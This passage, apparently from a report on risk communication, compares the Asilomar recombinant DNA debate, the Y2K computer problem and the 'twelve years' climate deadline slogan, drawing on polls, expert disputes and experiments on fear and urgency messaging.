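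Crowds at hearings are a poor guide to what most people thought, and surveys from the time are scarce. An editorial in the 1973 issue of *Science* that printed the Gordon Conference letter discussed a recent poll on trust in institutions and found no cause for "hysterical alarm" about the standing of science. Peterson writes that public opinion was very sceptical of recombinant DNA research by 1975, but she gives no figures. In a national survey for the US National Science Foundation in 1979, about two-thirds of Americans said that scientists should not do studies that could create new forms of life. Respondents probably imagined something more dramatic than a bacterium with one extra gene. Still, many people evidently objected to the idea itself, after most biologists had stopped worrying about accidents.

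### Why the alarm faded

The scientists' own worry faded mainly because they tested whether it was justified. Specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 and concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to become a dangerous gut germ. It could not colonise a normal human intestine, and a piece of foreign DNA did not make it infectious. Unmodified bacteria also tended to outcompete modified ones, and similar exchanges of DNA seemed to happen in nature anyway. The NIH began relaxing its rules at the end of 1978.

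Experience was also reassuring, as laboratories did more and more of the work without causing an outbreak. By 1991 none of the hazards debated at Asilomar had appeared. This record is weaker evidence of safety than the tests on K-12, because it may partly reflect the precautions. Some of the reassuring evidence had been available at Asilomar, where Anderson and a colleague presented experiments suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. The meeting moved too fast for participants to take in these results properly.

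Commercial interest grew at the same time. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976 to make medicines with the new method. The prospect of bacteria producing human insulin gave people a benefit to weigh against a hypothetical harm, and it gave researchers a reason to hurry. Early in 1977 Axel Ullrich, a young researcher in San Francisco, copied the rat insulin gene using a plasmid that an NIH committee had approved but the director had not yet certified. Cook-Deegan judges that the breach was accidental at first. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified plasmid, which turned out to be less safe than the first. The heads of the laboratory announced the success in May without mentioning the breach, which a reporter revealed in September.

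### A model, or too narrow a question?

Many scientists remember these years as a success. Researchers noticed a possible danger before anyone was hurt, stopped briefly and resumed under rules that they could loosen. The National Library of Medicine credits the guidelines with preventing problems while leaving scientists as free as possible, and it credits the scientists' caution with calming the public. The halt delayed little research, since it covered only some experiments and lasted for months.

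At Asilomar, the scientists discussed how to do the research safely, but not whether to do it or who should decide. Critics objected at the time that they had answered only the question they found easiest. Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists, sent the meeting an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the field alone. The participants never formally discussed the letter. The group's *Dealing With Experts* also argued that scientists whose careers depended on quick discoveries would weigh the risks differently from most working people.

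The organisers also left out biological warfare, with some reason, as most countries had recently agreed to ban biological weapons. But the Soviet Union signed the ban and then secretly built a huge weapons programme that later used genetic engineering. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA in those years, told The Harvard Crimson that fear of the technique had been both overblown and underblown, because nearly everyone thought about accidents and ignored deliberate misuse. The critics were right about weapons, though it is less clear that a meeting of molecular biologists could have done much about them.

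The later European response to genetically modified food tests the claim that the scientists should have involved the public more. At Asilomar they had noted that serious problems might arise when industry and agriculture used the method on a large scale, but they left those problems for later. When modified soya and maize reached European shops in the late 1990s, opposition was so strong that the European Union approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004. In the European Commission's Eurobarometer survey of 2010, 61 percent disagreed that the development of such food should be encouraged, and 23 percent agreed. Seventy percent called it fundamentally unnatural, an objection that no level of laboratory containment could answer. More than half, however, approved of gene therapy, which also depends on recombinant DNA, so people seem to have been judging the use and its benefits as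 much as the technique. Modified food had also arrived soon after the scandal over "mad cow disease", in which British officials had assured the public that beef was safe. Americans, whose scientists had taken the lead at Asilomar, bought modified food for years with much less protest, so the narrow agenda of 1975 can explain only part of the European reaction.

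## The year 2000 computer problem: a technical risk with a fixed date

Programmers in the 1990s knew exactly when computer clocks would reach 2000, a year that many programs could not read, whereas the biologists of 1974 could not say when, or whether, an engineered germ might escape. Storage was expensive in the 1960s and 1970s, so programmers usually wrote the year with two digits, such as 98 for 1998. Most expected their programs to be obsolete before the century ended, but companies and governments kept many of them running.

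In 2000, a program that took 00 to mean 1900 would work out the age of someone born in 1960 by subtracting 60 from 00, and get minus 60. A pension system might then stop or pay the wrong amount. People called this the year 2000 problem, the millennium bug or Y2K.

The repair was simple in principle. The New York Review of Books (1999) described it as finding every two-digit date and putting 19 or 20 in front. But a large bank had millions of lines of code, with dates in obscure places. Microchips embedded in lifts, pipelines and medical devices were even harder to assess. There were tens of billions of them, and at first nobody knew how many used the date. In late 1998 and early 1999 experts projected that 2 to 3 percent would fail. By the last months of 1999 tests suggested that 0.001 percent would, at least 2,000 times fewer.

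Forecasts of the damage ranged from a nuisance to "the end of the world as we know it", a phrase common enough to have its own acronym. In the foreword to Brown and Campbell's *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (1999), a Commerce Department report, the under secretary Robert Shapiro wrote that there was no close historical analogy from which to predict the consequences. He also expected failures to be spread over many months, since programs that use future dates, such as budgeting software, would have to process dates in 2000 before the year began.

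### Asking people to prepare without panicking

Programmers had discussed the fault since the 1980s, but politicians took little notice until the late 1990s, when it was too late for a cheap and complete repair. In February 1998 President Clinton set up a Council on Year 2000 Conversion, chaired by John Koskinen. The council held two "action weeks" for small businesses. Its free telephone line had taken more than 100,000 calls by April 1999 (President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, 1999). Britain put £70 million into a training programme for small and medium-sized firms.

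The US government also used disclosure rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, reminded companies that they had to tell investors about their Y2K risks. A February 1999 US Senate report called disclosure a year earlier "disappointingly low", because some companies had left Y2K out, saying it posed no material threat to them. Two acts of Congress gave companies less reason to keep quiet. One, in October 1998, limited their liability for statements they made in good faith, and the other, in July 1999, discouraged frivolous lawsuits.

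Warning households was more delicate, because their precautions could do harm. If enough people emptied their accounts, banks would run short of cash even if every computer worked. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans Shrugging Off Predictions of Y2K Nightmare* (1999) called this danger a self-fulfilling prophecy. The Red Cross advised people to prepare as if for a heavy snowstorm, with a few days' tinned food, a torch and batteries, according to Supermarket News' *Y2K Efforts Now Focus on Calming Consumers*. In November 1999 Koskinen told Congress that the country's basic infrastructure was ready but that "not every system will be fixed" (International Information Programs, *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations*, 1999).

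The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national efforts under the United Nations, concluded afterwards that bland assurances had not worked. The public wanted to know which systems were ready and what would happen if the others failed, and rumours spread where governments published nothing.

### What Americans expected

Gallup asked Americans about the problem five times in the last thirteen months of the century. Gallup's *American Concern About Y2K Continues to Drop* (1999) gives the full series, in percentages:

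| Response | Dec 1998 | Mar 1999 | Aug 1999 | Nov 1999 | Dec 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard a great deal about it | 39 | 56 | 64 | 70 | 67 |
| Expected major problems | 34 | 21 | 11 | 12 | 7 |
| Expected major problems for themselves | 14 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Thought banking systems likely to fail | 63 | 55 | 48 | 38 | 34 |
| Would stockpile food and water | 26 | 39 | 36 | 40 | 42 |
| Would avoid flying | 47 | 54 | 43 | 55 | 51 |
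| Would withdraw a large amount of cash | 31 | 30 | 25 | 25 | 21 |

Polls showed people growing calmer as the date approached, although according to construal level theory a nearer threat should feel more real. This does not refute the theory, because news of successful repairs was arriving over the same months. Plans to stockpile food rose while fear fell. The two trends are compatible, because someone who thinks a disaster unlikely may still buy a few bottles of water, as officials were recommending.

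The answers depended heavily on how the question was asked. The last three rows come from people who heard a list of precautions and said yes or no to each. Gallup asked the other half of its sample to name their precautions without a list. In December 1999, only 20 percent of that half mentioned food, 1 percent mentioned not flying, and about half planned nothing.

Two weeks later, in a poll of 622 adults on 28 December, 37 percent said major problems in the United States were at least somewhat likely. The 7 percent in the table came from a question that also offered "minor problems" as an answer. According to Gallup's *Public Skepticism About Extent of Y2K Computer Problems Proves Accurate* (2000), 59 percent in the 28 December poll called the warnings a necessary precaution and 38 percent called them an overreaction. Only 36 percent said they were likely to take any precautions themselves.

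### What they did

Banks prepared for a rush of withdrawals that mostly did not come. The Los Angeles Times' *As Y2K Fears Subside, So Do Cash Demands* (1999) reported that banks had more than doubled the cash in their vaults by Christmas, but withdrawals were still within the usual holiday range. In Gallup's December poll, 44 percent of consumers said they were likely to take out extra cash. Most of them planned to take less than $500, and some banks tried to talk customers out of larger sums.

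Lambert and Stanton report in *Opportunities and Challenges of the U.S. Dollar as an Increasingly Global Currency* that currency in circulation reached $601.2 billion in December 1999, up 22.1 percent in a year, compared with an average yearly rise of 8 percent. The increase was about $70 billion more than usual, and much of that extra cash came back within three months. But the total includes notes in bank vaults and abroad, where at least half of all dollars were held, so nobody can tell how much American households withdrew.

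Food sales suggest the same. Grocery sales rose 2.0 percent in December after 0.6 percent in November, and Supermarket News (2000) quoted an economist who attributed the December increase partly to Y2K. If 42 percent of households had each bought an extra week's food that month, sales would have risen by about a tenth. Some households may have shopped earlier, or counted a few tins as a stockpile. Albertson's sold a lot of tinned meat, water and batteries, but Winn-Dixie told Supermarket News there was "no evidence of Y2K buying".

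Many years later, only 7 percent of Americans aged 30 and over told YouGov they remembered their family stockpiling supplies, and 9 percent remembered withdrawing cash. Memories that old are unreliable, and the youngest respondents were small children at the time. Still, every measure suggests that fewer people prepared than had told interviewers they would.

### What it cost and what failed

Brown and Campbell estimated that American companies and public agencies spent about $100 billion, or $365 per resident. Worldwide estimates run from about $200 billion, which Koskinen thought most realistic, to $500 billion or more. Part of this money bought new equipment that organisations would soon have needed anyway.

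*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, lists hundreds of failures. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down. A South Korean court issued a trial summons dated 1900. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, made $50 million of payments a day late. Some failures were more worrying. A US military intelligence system that relied on satellites broke down, 8,900 people in the Russian far east lost their heating, and hospitals in Egypt and Sweden had trouble with dialysis machines.

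The committee could not verify every incident or be sure that Y2K had caused each one, but it found no serious disruption anywhere. The list of incidents is probably far from complete, since organisations had no reason to publicise faults they could quietly fix. Thirty-two countries reported no incidents to the official international website, although reliable news services had found many in those countries.

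### Did the repairs prevent a disaster?

Officials had no doubt that the repairs had been necessary. In International Information Programs' *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), Koskinen said that if everyone had stopped work on the problem two years earlier, the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened on 3 January and payroll systems would have failed. Los Angeles County, which had examined thousands of its systems, estimated that about 60 percent would have stopped.

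The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 1999 that most of the work was unnecessary, and set out the case more fully in *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005). He accepted that a few critical systems, such as aircraft navigation, needed repair in advance. For nearly everything else he recommended "fix on failure", which means correcting faults only after they appear, as organisations do with other software errors.

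Quiggin's main evidence was the countries and organisations that had done little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated late that year that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the bug was. A British task force told travellers to avoid Italy and Germany around the new year. Neither country suffered serious failures, nor did the many small firms and schools that had repaired nothing. Quiggin also thought 1999 had been a fair test, because many organisations, some of them badly prepared, had begun their 2000 financial year during 1999 and no critical system had failed.

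Defenders replied that late starters had needed to do less. Repairing business software cost one or two dollars a line in 1996, but better tools eventually cut this to a few cents. Early starters had also paid for the checks that showed lifts were safe and identified which parts of a chemical plant were at risk. Multinational companies had repaired their own systems in countries whose governments did little, and some operators had switched to manual control or turned their clocks back.

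The cooperation centre tried to show that countries' spending had differed less than it seemed. But its index, adjusted for the number of automated systems, still ran from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. Cheaper tools could explain a good part of that gap. Quiggin pointed out, though, that if countries could safely wait and learn from the Americans, Australia could have waited too.

Both sides overstate their case. Koskinen compared what happened with what would have happened if everyone had done nothing more, but the real alternative was to repair systems at banks and power companies and leave office equipment alone. Quiggin's 1999 test mainly covers programs that use future dates, and a machine that reads only the current date could not fail until January 2000. Italy also had some failures. The Senate committee's list includes problems at courthouses in Naples and Venice and a court computer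 system in Bari that erased its 1999 data. However, these were nuisances of the kind that a fix-on-failure approach is meant to handle.

Researchers could have gathered better evidence. They could have kept copies of the old software, run them with the clock set forward, and recorded which faults stopped a service and how long each took to fix. They could also have compared similar firms that had spent different amounts, with independent inspectors counting the failures instead of the firms reporting their own. Organisations did run the first kind of test on their own systems, but nobody combined the results into a serious evaluation. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion, and its official account of the programme was 17 pages long.

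Looking back after 25 years, Quiggin wrote in *Y2K* that hardly anyone had changed their mind. Programmers objected in the comments. One who had worked on software for medical laboratories had found faults that could have delayed urgent tests and left perishable samples to pile up. Another thought that Australia's welfare system would have failed to pay large numbers of people, perhaps for days. Quiggin agreed that the work had been worthwhile in large organisations with critical systems, but he had sat on the board of a government body that mainly produced reports, where the recommended checks extended to the microwave ovens. By then the two sides were mostly arguing about how far beyond critical systems the checks should have gone.

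### Why a heeded warning can look false

The economist Arthur (2000), in *The last word on Y2K*, told a parable about a German town that hears, just before the year 1000, that rats are coming. It hires rat preventers, and no rats appear. The city fathers, ashamed of the scare, complain to the preventers that the town had paid a fortune and there were no rats.

1 January 2000 would have been quiet if the repairs had worked or if there had never been much danger. A quiet day in places that made the repairs can't show which was true, so people debating the question keep returning to Italy and to small firms, where fewer repairs were made. In other cases there may be no unprotected place to use as a comparison. People who doubt warnings about AI often cite Y2K as an earlier panic, though whether a false alarm makes the public ignore the next warning is a separate question.

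The same ambiguity can protect an exaggerated warning. Quiggin noted that anyone who recommended a complete overhaul could credit it when nothing happened, while anyone who recommended waiting would be blamed for a single bad failure. Koskinen defended the spending with much the same argument, saying that no manager could have excused a system crash by pointing to the money saved.

### Why people acted

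Unlike the scientists who wanted international control of the bomb, people who warned about Y2K did not need rivals to trust one another. A bank could repair its own software whatever other banks did, and it would lose money and customers if it didn't. In the foreword to Brown and Campbell's report, Shapiro called this incentive the main reason that, by late 1999, Y2K no longer seemed to threaten the economy. Governments still had a role, because a power company's failure would also hurt people who had no say in its repairs.

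Efficacy, in the sense used in Witte's model of fear appeals, was high. Programmers knew what the fault was, could test whether they had fixed it and got faster with practice. Households had only small tasks. The calendar set the deadline, so nobody could accuse the forecasters of inventing it, and no government could postpone it.

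## Climate change and the message of twelve years left

Climate change has no single due date, unlike the Y2K fault, but from late 2018 many people believed that scientists had given the world twelve years to stop it. They had heard about a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises research for governments. Carbon Brief's *In-depth Q&A* (2018) describes the IPCC as a body of scientists and economists that the United Nations first convened in 1988. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments had promised to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures and to try for 1.5°C. They also asked the IPCC what the stricter limit would involve.

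### What the IPCC reported

The summary for policymakers in *Special Report* (Allen, Babiker and colleagues, 2018) estimated that human activity had warmed the world by about 1°C, with a likely range of 0.8 to 1.2°C. Warming was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the same rate.

They also examined pathways, which are model scenarios of future energy use, farming and emissions. In pathways that kept warming to 1.5°C or overshot it only slightly, carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45 percent from their 2010 level by 2030 and reached net zero around 2050. Net zero is the point at which people remove as much carbon dioxide as they emit. In most pathways that limited warming to 2°C, emissions fell by about 25 percent by 2030 and reached net zero around 2070.

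The expected damage grew with each fraction of a degree of warming. Coral reefs would decline by a further 70 to 90 percent at 1.5°C and by more than 99 percent at 2°C. The Arctic Ocean would have an ice-free summer about once a century at 1.5°C and at least once a decade at 2°C. Some effects would be irreversible, but the scientists forecast no worldwide catastrophe for 2030 or any other year.

### How 2030 became a deadline

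In *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) trace the slogan to the forecast that warming would reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052. That was 12 to 34 years from 2018, but the slogan included only the lower figure. The 45 percent cut in emissions also had a date of 2030.

The carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide people can still emit before warming passes a limit, led to a similar estimate. By one measure, the IPCC put the remaining budget at 420 billion tonnes for a two-in-three chance of staying below 1.5°C, and 580 billion for an even chance. The world was emitting about 42 billion tonnes a year, and at that rate it would use up those budgets in about 10 and 14 years. But because of uncertainty about how the climate responds to emissions, the budget could be 400 billion tonnes larger or smaller, a difference of more than nine years of emissions.

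Early news reports mostly kept the link to 1.5°C. The Guardian (2018) began its story with a warning that the world had only a dozen years to limit warming to that level, and that even half a degree more would significantly worsen drought, floods, heat and poverty. Other reports left out the 1.5°C limit. The Washington Post said the world had "barely 10 years to get climate change under control", according to Carbon Brief's *Scientists urge deep rapid change to limit warming* (2018). Scientific American's *Don't Fact-Check Scientific Judgment Calls* quotes the New York Post's headline, "Terrifying climate change warning: 12 years until we're doomed".

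In January 2019 Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a newly elected US congresswoman, said young people understood that "the world is going to end" in 12 years without action. Axios' *Climate scientists refute 12-year deadline to curb global warming* (2019) reported the remark along with scientists' objections to the deadline. In a video that April, Ocasio-Cortez said, more accurately, that the world had 12 years to halve its emissions.

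Roz Pidcock, a former head of communications for one of the IPCC's working groups, told Herr in *Stop the Clock* that 2030 was never part of the planned message and that its popularity came as a surprise. She saw the coverage change from "twelve years to cut emissions" to "twelve years to save the world". But the IPCC gave journalists some encouragement. On the day of publication, its Twitter account quoted a co-chair as saying that what happened between then and 2030 was "critical", according to TRANSCEND's *Global Warming Report, an 'Ear-Splitting Wake-Up Call' Warns UN Chief*.

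Myles Allen, an Oxford physicist and one of the IPCC report's lead authors, explained what was wrong with the slogan in *Why protesters should be wary of '12 years to climate breakdown' rhetoric* (2019). He wrote that the best estimates of current warming and its rate put 1.5°C at around 2040. To reach it by 2030, the world would already have to be at 1.2°C and warming by 0.25°C a decade, which was within the range of uncertainty but at the early end. He also argued that a further quarter of a degree would not feel like Armageddon to most people in 2030.

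"Twelve years to act" was misleading too, because emissions had to start falling immediately to be 45 percent lower by 2030. Even with those cuts, the chance of staying below 1.5°C was only between one in two and two in three. If governments missed the target, further cuts would still be worth making. Allen suggested talking about a clean-up bill instead of a deadline. Each year without cuts left today's teenagers about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to remove, which would cost £8 trillion at £200 a tonne.

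### Are deadlines dangerous?

Asayama and colleagues argued that politicians facing a tight deadline would look for ways to extend it. They could redefine success to allow temperatures to pass 1.5°C and come down later. They could also turn to solar geoengineering, which would hold temperatures down by reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. This would not cut emissions, and the world would still have to remove the carbon dioxide afterwards. Treating the deadline as an emergency might also make authoritarian measures seem acceptable, or policies that meet the target but treat people unfairly.

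They also worried about the cry-wolf effect. Climate damage is mostly gradual and intermittent, so people who expected a sudden disaster in 2030 might stop believing climate scientists when they did not see one. Gavin Schmidt, who directs a NASA climate institute, objected on scientific grounds, telling Axios, "All the time-limited frames are bullshit." Katharine Hayhoe, another climate scientist, had the opposite worry, that 12 years would sound like plenty of time and people would delay acting.

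There had been earlier deadlines. One campaign counted down 100 months to when the world would no longer be likely to stay below 2°C. When the time ran out, the geographer Mike Hulme, a co-author of the 2019 paper, wrote that nothing in the climate had changed that week (Hulme, in *Deadline-ism*). In June 2017 seven prominent figures in climate policy warned in a *Nature* essay, "Three years to safeguard our climate", that the Paris goals would become almost unattainable if emissions kept rising, or even stayed level, after 2020. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) revisited the essay when the three years were up. Emissions fell in 2020 because of the pandemic, but soon rose again.

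Hulme later said that people who hear about too many last chances respond with cynicism, despair or apathy. This psychological claim is plausible, but neither he nor Asayama's group measured whether missed climate deadlines had made anyone more cynical. Dierickx (2019), in *Climate Deadline or No Climate Deadline?*, complained about the lack of evidence and pointed out that climate negotiations and protest movements were already organised around a temperature target.

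HotWhopper (2019), a climate blog, replied that the world had several deadlines to meet and that meeting them is "called planning". It quoted a BBC report that governments would have to take the decisive political steps by the end of 2020 if emissions were to fall enough by 2030. Power stations take years to build, so an emissions target is of little use without a date for the first decisions. The column in Scientific American defended politicians who talked about 10 or 12 years. It described the IPCC report as the collective judgement of 86 authors and review editors, which allows a range of fair readings, and criticised newspapers for fact-checking language they had used in their own headlines.

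Much of this dispute concerned two different messages: a deadline for governments to act and a date on which disaster arrives. The planning argument supports only the deadline. The cry-wolf argument applies mainly to the date of disaster, but a deadline for action can also discourage people once it passes. Allen told Herr that if emissions did not fall as planned, people might conclude that cutting them had failed and that only geoengineering was left.

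Asayama and colleagues wanted the IPCC to challenge the slogan openly, and accused it and most climate scientists of keeping silent. This was a little harsh, since several scientists had already objected in Axios. In an Associated Press fact check quoted by Daily Kos' *It is the AP that is incorrect about climate change*, James Skea, a co-chair of the report, also denied that the panel had given the world a 12-year limit for saving itself. His correction never became as famous as the slogan.

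The slogan accompanied much activism. In the months after the report, pupils in many countries went on strike, the protest group Extinction Rebellion blocked roads in London, and the British parliament declared a climate emergency. Greta Thunberg had begun her school strike in Stockholm in August 2018, two months before the report, so Asayama and colleagues oversimplify when they credit the headlines with sparking these events. Pidcock thought it hard to argue that the slogan had been ineffective. The Bennett School (2021), a policy institute at Cambridge, called emergency rhetoric "a useful tool of mobilisation, not an approach to policy".

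### As 1.5°C came near

By the autumn of 2023, people were describing the 1.5°C goal as "in intensive care" and "on life support". *Why 1.5°C Matters* (Allen, 2023) called these phrases lurid. Global temperatures that September were close to 1.9°C above pre-industrial levels, but a single hot month does not break the limit, which applies to a long-term average that smooths out natural swings.

2024 was the first calendar year above 1.5°C, and 2025 was slightly cooler, at a little over 1.4°C. At the end of 2025 the long-term average was still below 1.5°C, but close enough that it now looks more likely to pass that limit early in the IPCC's range of dates than late. The slogan's date for 1.5°C may therefore be about right, although its prediction of what would follow was wrong. Global fossil fuel emissions reached a record in 2025, so a 45 percent cut by 2030 is no longer realistic.

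In *Notes from the other existential risk*, a climate campaigner writing as climatexai recalls that the temperatures of 2024 put the movement on the defensive, because many people had come to think of 1.5°C as a cliff edge. Campaigners had to explain that they had not lost, and hurriedly rebuilt their message around the idea that every fraction of a degree matters, a point the IPCC's scientists had been making since 2018.

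That is one campaigner's impression, and there is little evidence about the wider public. DeSmog's *Despite Trump Actions, the Most Dangerous Climate Argument Today Isn't Denial* (April 2026) described research in which many people accepted that climate change was real but doubted the policies for dealing with it. Their doubt may reflect fatigue after years of urgent messages, or simply a dislike of paying more for fuel. To tell whether passing 1.5°C made people give up, researchers would need to have surveyed the same people before and after 2024.

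### Experiments on dire messages

People who warn against frightening the public about climate change often cite two small experiments by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer of the University of California, Berkeley. They proposed in *Apocalypse Soon?* (Feinberg, 2011) that dire messages threaten people's belief that the world is just and orderly, and that some people protect this belief by doubting global warming.

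The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes both experiments. In the first, 97 students read a news article that began with facts from the IPCC. Half read a version that ended with apocalyptic consequences, and the other half read one that ended with possible solutions, such as new technology. Students who read the dire ending became more sceptical about global warming, especially if they had agreed beforehand with statements such as "people get what they deserve". Those who read about solutions became more open to the idea that global warming was real.

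The two articles differed in both fear and hope, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. In the second experiment, 45 volunteers unscrambled sentences, and about half of them were given sentences about justice prevailing. All of them then watched a video of children in danger from global warming. Those who had read about justice were more sceptical afterwards and less willing to reduce their own emissions. Everyone saw the same video, so this is evidence about belief in a just world and does not show that the video itself backfired. Both experiments also had fewer than fifty people in each group, which is too few to support a general rule.

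In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test of eleven expert-suggested interventions, with 59,440 people in 63 countries. They randomly assigned each person to one intervention or to a control group that read a passage from a literary text. They measured belief in climate change, support for policies such as carbon taxes, and willingness to share a fact about food and emissions on social media.

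For the last measure, participants could complete up to eight pages of a tedious task, picking out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid to have a tree planted for each completed page.

| What the researchers measured | Best intervention | Difference from control (94% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief, from 0 to 100 | Making climate change feel closer | 2.3 points (1.6 to 2.9) |
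| Policy support, from 0 to 100 | Writing a letter to someone in a future generation | 2.6 points (2.0 to 3.2) |
| Willingness to share the fact | Inducing negative emotions | 12.1% more (9.8 to 14.6) |
| Pages of the tree-planting task | None | No increase, and some interventions reduced it |

Provoking negative emotions increased sharing far more than any approach increased belief or policy support. But people whose negative emotions were provoked then planted fewer trees, as did those who wrote letters or read messages that made climate change feel closer. A campaign judged by shares could therefore look very successful without getting anyone to do more.

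The interventions that reduced tree planting also took the longest to complete, so participants may have lost patience with the survey rather than been put off by fear. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, some of the reductions remained, but five other interventions seemed to increase planting. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main results. Average belief in climate change was already about 86 out of 100, so people who were convinced had little room to increase their belief. Some messages raised belief among sceptics, but most of the benefits were among people who were not sceptical.

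### Experiments on deadlines and urgency

Patrice Kohl and Neil Stenhouse tested the twelve-year message in an experiment with more than 1,000 members of an online panel, described in the University of Central Florida's *Deadlines May Be Effective in Building Support for Climate Change Action*. One group read a news article that gave a deadline for meaningful action, another read an article that mentioned the deadline and then refuted it, and a control group read nothing.

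Compared with the control group, people who read about the deadline thought climate change was more severe and were more supportive of making it a government priority. They also felt more able to do something about it, individually and together, whereas critics had feared the opposite. Reading the refutation also made people feel more able to act, but it did not significantly raise support for political action.

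This experiment is the most direct evidence against the claim that a deadline makes people despair. It is weaker evidence that deadlines work, because the control group read no article, and any article about climate change might have had some of the same effects. Comparing the two articles with each other is a better test, but a significant effect for one and not the other does not prove that they differed. The experiment also measured immediate responses while the deadline was still years away, whereas Asayama's group was worried about what happens after it passes.

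Few experiments have changed the date in a climate message while keeping the rest constant. In one international experiment, researchers randomly varied the theme, scale and tone of messages in favour of climate policy, and whether they referred to the present, 2030 or 2050. References to the present increased support, as did positive messages and those about health.

Whether a warning gives a calendar date or the time remaining also seems to matter. In *Temporal Frames of Environmental Threats*, Tetik and Faro (2025) told one group that the Amazon rainforest would become a savannah by 2064, and another that this would happen in 41 years. On a scale from 1 (very short) to 7 (very long), the first group rated the wait at 2.46 on average and the second at 2.17. In a field experiment with 23,035 users of a news service, 2.5 percent opened a notification that drought would displace 700 million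 people "in 7 years", compared with 1.9 percent when it said "by 2030".

In another test, Tetik and Faro asked 295 people which of two endangered species should receive a $100 donation from the researchers. Of those who read how many years Andean bears had left, 54 percent chose the bears, compared with 41 percent of those who read the year the bears would die out. These were real choices, but opening a news story or deciding where the researchers' donation went cost participants nothing. The experiments also show only that a countdown feels more urgent than the equivalent date. They did not test whether people respond more to a threat seven years away than to one forty years away.

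Stressing urgency has done less to build support for climate policies. *Emphasizing urgency of climate change is insufficient to increase policy support* (Rinscheid and Fesenfeld, 2021) reports framing experiments with 9,911 eligible voters in Germany and the United States, in which stressing urgency alone was not enough to build that support. The economist Stantcheva and her colleagues surveyed 40,000 people in 20 countries and showed some of them educational videos. Videos explaining how climate policies worked increased support for them, but videos about the effects of climate change did not. People were more supportive if they thought a policy would reduce emissions without hurting poorer households or their own.

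This fits the evidence on fear appeals, where messages were more effective if they said that the recommended action works. A voter who is already alarmed about climate change may still oppose a carbon tax because it looks like a way of raising money, and another warning about 2030 would not address that objection.

### Young people's distress

Allen wrote in 2019 that a colleague's 11-year-old had come home in tears after being told that civilisation might not survive long enough for her to have children. In 2021 the psychotherapist Caroline Hickman and colleagues published a survey of how common such feelings were. They questioned 1,000 people aged 16 to 25 in each of ten countries, including Nigeria, India, the Philippines, Brazil and the United States.

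*Hope and Fear*, a later study of adolescents in California, summarises the earlier survey's results. Fifty-nine percent of respondents were very or extremely worried about climate change, and 45 percent said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. Three-quarters found the future frightening, and 39 percent were hesitant to have children. *How children make sense of climate change* reports that 56 percent agreed that "humanity is doomed".

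Some of these answers need careful interpretation. People agree with a statement on a list more readily than they would think of it themselves, as with Gallup's questions about Y2K. *Climate change-related anxiety and worry in children, adolescents, and young adults*, a review of the field, also notes that researchers use terms such as climate anxiety, worry and distress inconsistently. Worry about a real danger is not a mental illness, and it can lead people to act.

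The survey cannot show that campaigners' messages caused the distress, because Hickman and colleagues questioned each person once and did not control what anyone had heard. Alarming messages may make young people anxious, but anxious young people may also look for more of them. Some respondents had lived through typhoons or heatwaves, which could have frightened them without any slogan. Distress was correlated with the feeling that governments had failed, according to *International Conference on Population and Development (ICPD) Programme of Action*, but either could have led to the other.

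To separate these causes, researchers would have to give randomly chosen groups different messages and follow their mood for weeks. Frightening teenagers for that long would be hard to justify ethically. Researchers could more easily test whether a calmer message, or one that suggests something to do, reduces distress among people who are already worried.

### Advantages that other warners lacked

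Climate communicators had better evidence than most people who warn about new technologies. Thermometer records let the IPCC compare current temperatures with an average for 1850 to 1900. Scientists had also detected changes in some kinds of extreme weather over periods in which the world warmed by only about half a degree. They could therefore check their forecasts against damage that had already occurred, while the biologists at Asilomar could discuss only hypothetical accidents.

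They also had a standing body, the IPCC, to assess the evidence. It uses agreed terms for probability, in which "likely" means a chance of at least 66 percent and "very likely" at least 90 percent. It separately states its confidence in a finding, based on the quality of the evidence and how far it agrees. Readers can therefore tell a strong conclusion from a tentative one without knowing the scientists involved.

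Governments approve the summary line by line. Allen spent several days in October 2018 explaining to their delegates what the scientists could and could not say about how close the world was to 1.5°C of warming. Saudi Arabia had reportedly threatened to block key findings, but seems to have failed. A government that has accepted a sentence this way will find it harder to dismiss later.

The IPCC accepted the invitation to write the report in April 2016 and published it two and a half years later, drawing on decades of research. This process would be too slow for a harm expected within three years. It also gave the scientists little control over what the public heard. Within months, the slogan had dropped the word "likely" and the range of years from 2031 to 2052.

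### Partisan division

The length of the climate campaign also hurt it politically. In the late 1990s, Republicans and Democrats in the United States gave fairly similar answers when pollsters asked whether global warming had begun, but their views later moved far apart. Fossil fuel companies contributed to the split by paying for years of efforts to spread doubt, and politicians of both parties contributed by making the issue part of their identity. But decades of campaigning also gave opponents plenty of time to organise, and association with one party made the message less persuasive to supporters of the other.

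The twelve-year deadline became part of this conflict when Ocasio-Cortez used it to promote the Green New Deal, a broad climate and economic plan. In a later survey experiment with 1,203 residents of the rural western United States, calling a package of climate policies "the Green New Deal" lowered support for it by 9.1 percentage points. Telling people about the effects of climate change in their own region did not remove the drop.

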